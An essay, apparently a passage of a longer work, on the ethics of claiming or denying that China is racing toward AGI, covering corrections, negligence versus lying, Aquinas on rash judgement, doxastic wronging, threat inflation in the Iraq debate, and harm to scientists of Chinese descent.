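A speaker should correct herself when a source she relied on turns out to be weaker than she thought. If she told an audience that the five-year plan makes AGI a national goal, and then learns that the phrase may mean general-purpose AI and that the verb is only "explore", she owes them a correction. This holds even if she still believes for other reasons that China is racing toward AGI, because her claim about the plan may be what persuaded them.

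An analyst should also revise her claim when she would no longer word it the same way. A shift from 12% to 17% matters little, but people who planned around "very unlikely" would plan differently around "likely". Numbers also make revising easier. An analyst who says 15% in December and 40% in March, if Beijing pools its chips in between, has only updated an estimate. One who said flatly that China wasn't racing has to retract the claim, and will be tempted to wait.

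A later event can't make an earlier claim correct. Helberg said in 2024 that China *is* racing, and if the Politburo announced an AGI programme in 2027, that wouldn't show he was right in 2024. Similarly, someone who put the chance of such a programme at 15% would have nothing to retract if Beijing never started one.

People sometimes exaggerate what a careful speaker said. Lovely never said that China wasn't racing, but a newsletter came close to attributing that claim to him. Speakers can't correct every paraphrase, but if a committee or a large newspaper turns "some Chinese companies" into "China" and attributes the claim to a speaker, she should ask for a correction, particularly when the exaggeration helps her side.

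A correction should reach the people who heard the mistake. Someone who testified before Congress should write to the committee and ask it to put the letter in the record. Someone who posted online should mark the change at the top of the original and post again, because most people who saw the first version won't come back to it. A silent edit protects the writer's reputation but leaves those readers misinformed. The headline matters most, because many people may read nothing else. A LessWrong author accepted that 通用人工智能 might not mean AGI, but his title had said that China was making AGI part of its plan, and many people would have seen only the title.

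A correction should also say what was wrong, what replaces it, and what still stands. It can be short, as in "I said that the plan sets a goal of reaching AGI. It calls for exploring paths to general AI but sets no target. I still think that Beijing's interest is growing."

Doubters have the same duty to revise their claims, and they may have more to revise at the moment. Anyone who said in early 2025 that Chinese companies weren't spending serious money, or that officials didn't care about the frontier, should reconsider given the spending in 2026 and the reported pressure to match Anthropic's Mythos.

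### Before printing it

A reporter with an hour before deadline can't read a 793-page report, but she can search it for "AGI". In November 2024 that would have taken a minute and given her an obvious question for Helberg: where in the report is the evidence? A few other questions are useful for almost anyone who makes or denies the claim.

- Who in China do you mean, and has anyone in the government told them to do this?
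- What would you call AGI?
- Out of a hundred, how likely is it that you're right?
- Did you learn this from a Chinese source, from intelligence, or from other people in Washington?
- What would you expect to see if you were wrong, and have you checked?

The answers may improve the quotation. A commissioner who says "maybe 60%" might prefer to be quoted saying that. If he has a document in Chinese, the reporter can have someone who knows the language read it.

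If he has no evidence, she can leave the sentence out, since the Commission's recommendation was news without it, or she can print it and tell readers what she found. She could write, "The report does not present evidence that China is racing to build AGI," which is thirteen words and would have fit even in a 300-word story.

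## Whether overstating an adversary's intentions is a separate wrong

Someone who says on weak evidence that China's leaders are racing toward AGI may be making a false claim, may have been careless, and may cause harm, for instance by helping to start the race she warns about. Some moral traditions add that it is wrong in itself to think or speak badly of others without good grounds. If so, she may owe somebody an apology even if her exaggeration did no harm. Otherwise, her critics should object only to her evidence and the consequences of her claim.

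To overstate is to claim more than the evidence supports, so, as with Clifford's shipowner, a lucky guess is no defence.

### Lies, indifference, negligence and honest mistakes

If a commissioner thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing toward AGI but says flatly that it is, he is lying, because he believes his claim is probably false. It would be a lie even if China turned out to be racing.

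The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes lying from indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether what he says is true. An executive would be a bullshitter if he put a line about China into a policy submission because it persuades officials, without asking himself whether it was right. A useful test is whether any discovery about China would have made him cut the line.

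A negligent speaker cares about the truth but doesn't check her claims. She might rely on a summary that translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" without looking at the original. A speaker who checked thoroughly and was still fooled by a good forgery has made an honest mistake and owes her audience only a correction.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, quotes an unnamed Bush administration official who said they had not lied about Iraq's weapons and that it was "just a matter of emphasis". Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, accepts something similar and finds it more disturbing than lying, because both left and right normally talk about national security this way. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a "long tradition of overstatement" in preparing the public for sacrifice.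 A speaker can overstate a threat with only true statements by leaving out facts that point the other way.

### Two witnesses

Suppose that two experts testify to Senate committees. Adams says that Chinese laboratories have a million of the newest AI chips. Burke says that China's leaders have ordered an urgent effort to reach AGI first. Each relies on a single informant who has perhaps a 40% chance of being right, and neither mentions any doubt. Both informants are wrong, and each statement leads Congress to spend $10 billion on an unnecessary programme. The evidence was equally weak and the harm equally great, so if Burke has done something worse than Adams, it must be because his claim was about intentions.

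Burke's claim is harder for China to disprove than Adams's. Beijing could refute Adams by opening its data centres, and outsiders might do so without Beijing's help, using sales records and electricity use. Beijing could deny Burke's claim, but a government that had ordered a race would deny it too. The Iraq debate included both kinds of claim. Kaufmann reports that in March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector said inspectors could complete Iraq's disarmament within months. The administration claimed that Saddam Hussein was willing to attack Americans at almost any risk to himself, which no inspection could have confirmed or refuted.

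This is only a difference of degree. Kaufmann points out that before the war nobody could be certain that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons, because the facilities are easy to hide. A scattered stock of smuggled chips might also be hard to rule out, while an order to race would eventually affect budgets and the distribution of chips. The difference also seems to be a matter of care, since a careful speaker wants better evidence before risking a mistake that will be hard to correct. So Burke may have been more careless than Adams, whose evidence was equally good, but that doesn't make his statement a separate kind of wrong.

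An overstatement about an adversary's intentions wrongs the people it describes, if it ever does, only when it accuses them of something. Suppose Burke had instead told the senators, on the same weak evidence, that China's leaders had secretly decided never to build AGI. Beijing would find this just as hard to disprove, and it could do just as much harm, but China's leaders would have little reason to feel wronged.

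Saying that a country is racing toward AGI isn't obviously an accusation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that America race toward AGI, so its members can't consistently treat the same conduct as disgraceful in China. Burke's claim becomes an accusation if he adds a discreditable purpose, such as dominating other countries, or if he knows that his audience will assume one, as audiences in Washington often do.

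### Rash judgement

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, would probably have blamed Burke more than Adams. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he called a judgement rash if it rested on slight evidence about something doubtful or hidden, such as another person's intentions. He thought that beginning to doubt someone on slight evidence was a minor fault that nobody entirely avoids, but that treating a person's wickedness as certain on such evidence was a grave fault if the matter was serious. He also held that thinking badly of someone without sufficient cause shows them contempt, which he counted as an injury in itself.

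Aquinas also came close to the distinction between the two witnesses. He wrote that our opinions do not harm things, so when we judge things we should try only to be accurate. When we judge people, we should interpret doubtful signs in their favour unless there is clear evidence against them. He accepted that a charitable judge might be wrong more often, but thought it better to be wrong often by thinking well of the wicked than less often by thinking ill of the good.

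An intelligence analyst can't interpret every ambiguous document in Beijing's favour, because she would underestimate the threat and her fellow citizens would bear the risk. The Western scientists who believed the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak interpreted the evidence charitably and were mistaken.

Aquinas allowed people who need a remedy for a possible evil to suppose the worst, because a remedy that works against a greater evil will also work against a lesser one. A modern encyclopedia entry, *Rash Judgment*, likewise permits prudent precautions against people we have no right to condemn. This reasoning applies better to tighter security at AI laboratories than to an American crash programme, which could make the evil it is meant to remedy more likely.

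He also thought that suspicion had three causes: being bad oneself, disliking the person one suspects, and long experience. He considered the third more respectable because experience can lead to certainty. An executive who is trying to reach AGI before everyone else may find it obvious that Beijing is doing the same, but that belief is mainly evidence about the executive. A specialist who has spent thirty years watching the Party launch industrial campaigns has better grounds for suspicion.

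Even if we drop the rule of charity, Aquinas still forbids us to treat a bad intention as certain on slight evidence. An analyst who gives a 15% chance that China is racing toward AGI would not violate this prohibition. But violating it might be wrong only because it is careless.

### Beliefs that wrong the people they are about

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that a belief can wrong a person directly, apart from anything the believer did before or after forming it. ("Doxastic" means to do with belief.) They imagine a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who goes to a reception and doesn't drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells it and concludes that he has relapsed. She could apologise for not asking him first, or for the look on her face, but he would find either apology incomplete if she still believed he had relapsed.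 Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself is part of what wronged him.

A sceptic can say that morality adds nothing to the ordinary standards of evidence. If the wife's evidence was too weak, she already had a reason not to believe it, and if her evidence was strong enough, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Marušić and White include this among the puzzles that any theory on which beliefs can wrong people has to solve (*How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, 2018).

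Basu and Schroeder answer that moral considerations partly determine how much evidence is enough. They discuss John Hope Franklin, a Black member of an exclusive club in Washington, whom another member mistook for one of the staff. Almost all the members were white and almost all the staff were Black, so statistically it was a good guess. Evidence that strong would be enough for many everyday beliefs, such as those about the weather. Basu and Schroeder think it wasn't enough for this one, because the more serious the moral objection to a belief, the more evidence the belief requires.

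On their theory, a belief that meets every standard of evidence wrongs nobody, even if it is false. An analyst deceived by an expertly forged Politburo order would owe China's leaders no apology. A belief can therefore wrong someone only if it also fails a standard of evidence. The theory adds a moral reason to require more evidence, and it identifies who is owed the apology.

*There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* rejects even this. It argues that the wrong always lies in something other than the belief itself, such as how someone gathered the evidence. In the example, the wife should have asked her husband before making up her mind. But Burke told a Senate committee what he believed about China's leaders. Speaking is an action, so people who deny that a belief alone can wrong anyone can still accept that a public accusation can.

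*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but probabilities can't, partly because someone who forms a belief closes the inquiry, while someone who adjusts a probability doesn't. If that is right, people who worry about being unfair to China's leaders have another reason to use numbers, as in "there's a 15% chance that Xi has ordered a race", instead of saying "Xi has ordered a race".

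The alcoholic and the club member are both individuals. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, bases this kind of wrong on the part that beliefs play in our relationships. An American witness has no personal relationship with the Chinese state, so the theory doesn't automatically extend to governments.

### Can anyone wrong a state?

A speaker can misrepresent a state's intentions only if the state has some. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms views and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. They add that its views needn't match those of its members.

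Suppose three leaders agree that China should race if and only if AGI is feasible soon and reaching it first would bring a lasting advantage.

| | Is AGI feasible soon? | Would being first bring a lasting advantage? | Should China race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader B | Yes | No | No |
| Leader C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

China races if the leaders vote on the two factual questions and act on what the answers imply, but not if they vote directly on whether to race. The state's intention therefore depends on how the leaders vote as well as on what they believe, and China could race even though two of its three leaders opposed it. Someone who quoted all three accurately could still be wrong about what China intends.

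A state can have intentions without being able to suffer a wrong. It has no feelings, and it is doubtful that it has dignity. List and Pettit hold organisations responsible for what they do but don't give them the same moral status as people. They think that what is good or bad for an organisation ultimately matters because of its effects on individuals.

A country or company can be wronged without having feelings. Breaking a treaty wrongs the other country, and companies can sue for libel in many places. However, these rules exist to protect people, such as the treaty partner's citizens or the company's owners. Governments have a weaker claim to a good name because people need to be able to criticise them. For this reason, Britain's highest court ruled in 1993 that a local council could not sue for libel.

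A government's demand for an apology is poor evidence that the state itself was wronged in the way a husband can be, because a government can demand an apology as part of a negotiation. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died after colliding with an American surveillance plane, and China released the plane's crew only after Washington wrote that it was "very sorry".

A secretive government has little standing to complain when outsiders overstate its intentions. The Party controls what it discloses, and could end much of the speculation by publishing more about its plans. Its secrecy is a good reason not to give Beijing the benefit of the doubt, and to prepare for worse possibilities than its public documents suggest. But secrecy doesn't provide the evidence that Burke lacks. Most Chinese citizens have no say over what the Politburo publishes, so they still have grounds to complain.

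But the state's leaders are people. Suppose Burke had said that Xi personally planned to use AGI to subjugate other countries. That would have been a grave accusation against a particular man, with a 40% chance of being true. Xi would have a legitimate complaint even if every senator ignored the testimony, though a minor one, since few people are better able to answer their critics. If Burke had said only that China was racing, without suggesting any disgraceful purpose, the leaders would have little to complain about except that he was mistaken.

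### What an inflated threat does to the speaker's own public

Political scientists call this kind of overstatement "threat inflation". The publisher's summary of a book edited by Thrall and Cramer defines it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann distinguishes it from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough. People who doubt a threat can show the same signs when they play it down.

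| Sign | In someone who overstates the race | In someone who understates it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that disinterested experts wouldn't find plausible | "The Politburo has certainly ordered a race" | "Nobody in China is trying to build AGI" |
| The same extreme answer to loosely related questions | Beijing has hidden chips, wants AGI first and will ignore every safety promise | Beijing has few chips, no interest in AGI and means every safety promise |
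| Double standards | Takes the security minister literally and dismisses the vice premier as a diplomat | Takes the vice premier literally and dismisses the security minister as an alarmist |
| Circular reasoning | China wants AGI, so its data centres must be for AGI, which proves that China wants it | China doesn't want AGI, so its data centres must be for shopping, which proves that it doesn't |

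Kaufmann studied the American debate before the Iraq war. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction unless provoked. The administration released part of their estimate but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. In polls by late 2002, between 70% and 90% of Americans expected him to make such an attack sooner or later. Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

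Kaufmann starts from the theory that democracies resist bad wars because voters in the middle have good reason to examine the arguments. This theory works best when a debate is about one issue, because a losing side can sometimes win by making a different issue more important. Before 2002, most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq within its region. The administration avoided disputing this directly by changing the subject to whether Hussein would attack Americans at home.

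Suppose that 60 out of 100 voters want strict safety rules for AI companies and 40 don't. The companies' allies persuade people that the real issue is whether China will reach AGI first. If 20 of the 60 decide that beating China matters more, and believe that strict rules would slow America down, the rules lose by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 voters would still prefer them if China weren't a concern.

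Changing the subject wrongs voters if the new issue depends on a claim that the speaker knows she can't support or hasn't bothered to check. It isn't wrong in itself. One of Kaufmann's examples is the Republican Party's rise in the 1850s, when the main issue in American politics shifted from economic policy to slavery, which deserved to be the main issue.

Claims about intentions are particularly useful for this purpose because domestic critics find them hard to challenge. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann none questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions. A politician who says a foreign enemy may not be so hostile risks looking unpatriotic or weak. The AI debate has been more open so far. For example, Kyle Chan told a House committee in 2026 that reaching AGI was not the goal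 of Chinese policymakers.

Overstating an adversary's intentions could be a wrong apart from any harm it causes. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's mole is cancerous. She thinks he should have it removed, but she knows he puts things off, so she tells him it is cancer. He agrees to the operation, which goes well, and the mole turns out to be cancerous. What she said was true, she had examined him carefully, and he is better off. He can still complain that the decision was his and that she took it from him by misrepresenting what she knew.

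A witness who exaggerates to get good policy out of Congress is trying to get around the judgement of the senators and the voters they represent. This wrong is separate from falsity, carelessness and harm, because a speaker can commit it without any of them. For example, she can mislead her audience by choosing which true sentences to include. A speaker who wants to move people and doesn't care whether they have good reasons commits a similar wrong. A merely negligent speaker isn't trying to get around anyone's judgement, so carelessness and harm are enough to explain what she did wrong.

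Listeners differ in how much they discount political exaggeration. Experienced staffers may hear "China is racing" as "some people are worried about China", while other voters take it literally. The exaggeration then mainly misleads the people least able to check it, which is a problem for the defense that everyone in politics knows to discount what they hear.

Scholars disagree about how much the Bush administration's exaggerations explain public support for the Iraq war, and Krebs and Kaufmann offer competing explanations in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains why threat inflation succeeded, and notes that the opposition had already fallen silent in early 2002. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* emphasises interest groups, arguing that the people who gain from an expansive foreign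 policy have more reason to organise because its benefits are concentrated and its costs are widely shared. Which explanation is right affects how much harm we should attribute to any one speech. But exaggeration can wrong people even when it doesn't change their decision, as when a doctor overstates a danger to a patient who has already decided to have an operation.

Understating a threat wrongs the public in the same way. A speaker who plays down China's ambitions because she wants to sell chips there or fears starting a panic also takes a decision away from people who had a right to make it. Aquinas may be right that only an unfairly bad opinion injures the person being judged, but citizens who rely on an unfairly good one can end up unprotected. Charity therefore doesn't justify a habit of minimising Chinese intentions.

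### Scientists of Chinese descent

An accusation against a country can also affect people whom others associate with it. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied scientists of Chinese descent in America after the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of technology and secrets, in 2018. The study used data on more than 200 million scientific papers to follow researchers with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later moved abroad. It also surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities.

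*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. The Initiative probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because departures had already been rising for years and researchers also had good reasons to move to China, including more money and prestige.

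The researchers carried out the survey online between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had one) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
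| Felt unwelcome | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |

These figures describe only the people who answered, and the most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. The survey also had no comparison group of other scientists, who might have had some of the same complaints. An earlier survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, did include scientists of both Chinese and non-Chinese descent, according to the Committee's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021). Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that it received 1,949 responses from 83 universities.

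Neither survey is evidence about the effects of saying that China is racing toward AGI. Both ended before the release of ChatGPT, when the AGI version of the claim was still uncommon, and the published results of the Xie survey concern academic life in general. Respondents chose from five reasons for feeling unsafe. American investigations of Chinese-origin researchers were chosen by 67%, and anti-Asian hatred and violence by 65%. Only 38% chose the reason closest to political speech, that American officials often attack the Chinese government or its policies, and most of those attacks have nothing to do with AGI.

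Other research also suggests that investigations did much of the damage. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences after the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began its investigations. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding for several years. The Justice Department brought more than 20 cases against scientists under the China Initiative, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*.

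Speech may still have mattered indirectly, because officials are more willing to investigate people the public already distrusts. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* connects the China Initiative to the common American view of China as an adversary. If people come to see AGI as a decisive weapon, a researcher from Beijing at an American laboratory could face the same suspicion. A speaker should count that serious harm when she decides how much evidence she needs. She can reduce the risk by naming the Politburo or a company when she means one of them, instead of saying "the Chinese".

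But this is still harm, which our original list already includes, so it doesn't make the race claim a separate wrong. It would be different if a speaker said that Chinese-born engineers at American laboratories were probably helping Beijing. She would be accusing particular people because of their origin, which is very close to what happened to Franklin at his club. The engineers would have a complaint against her even if nobody investigated them. The claim that China's leaders are racing toward AGI doesn't imply that these engineers are helping them.

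### Whom the speaker has wronged

If Burke knowingly hid his doubts from the senators, he wronged them by taking away their chance to judge the evidence for themselves. Adams wronged them in the same way if she hid hers. This wrong doesn't reduce to carelessness or harm, but it isn't limited to claims about intentions. It is only easier to commit with such claims, because neither Beijing nor a nervous senator can easily challenge them.

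Whether Burke also wronged anyone in China depends on what he said. I find no good reason to think the Chinese state itself can suffer this wrong. A particular leader can, if Burke accused him of something disgraceful on weak evidence. The two wrongs call for different remedies. Burke should tell the committee how weak his evidence was, whatever he said about China. If he accused Xi of planning to subjugate other countries, he should also publicly withdraw the accusation.

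By this standard, some critics of the race claim are more at fault than many of the people who make it. A critic who says "The head of that company is lying about China to win contracts" accuses a particular person of fraud and makes a claim about his intentions that he can hardly disprove, whereas "China is racing toward AGI" names no one and needn't describe anything shameful. A critic who knows only that the executive profits from fear of China should say that the executive has a financial interest and hasn't shown his evidence. Readers can check both statements, and neither requires the critic to know what the executive believes.
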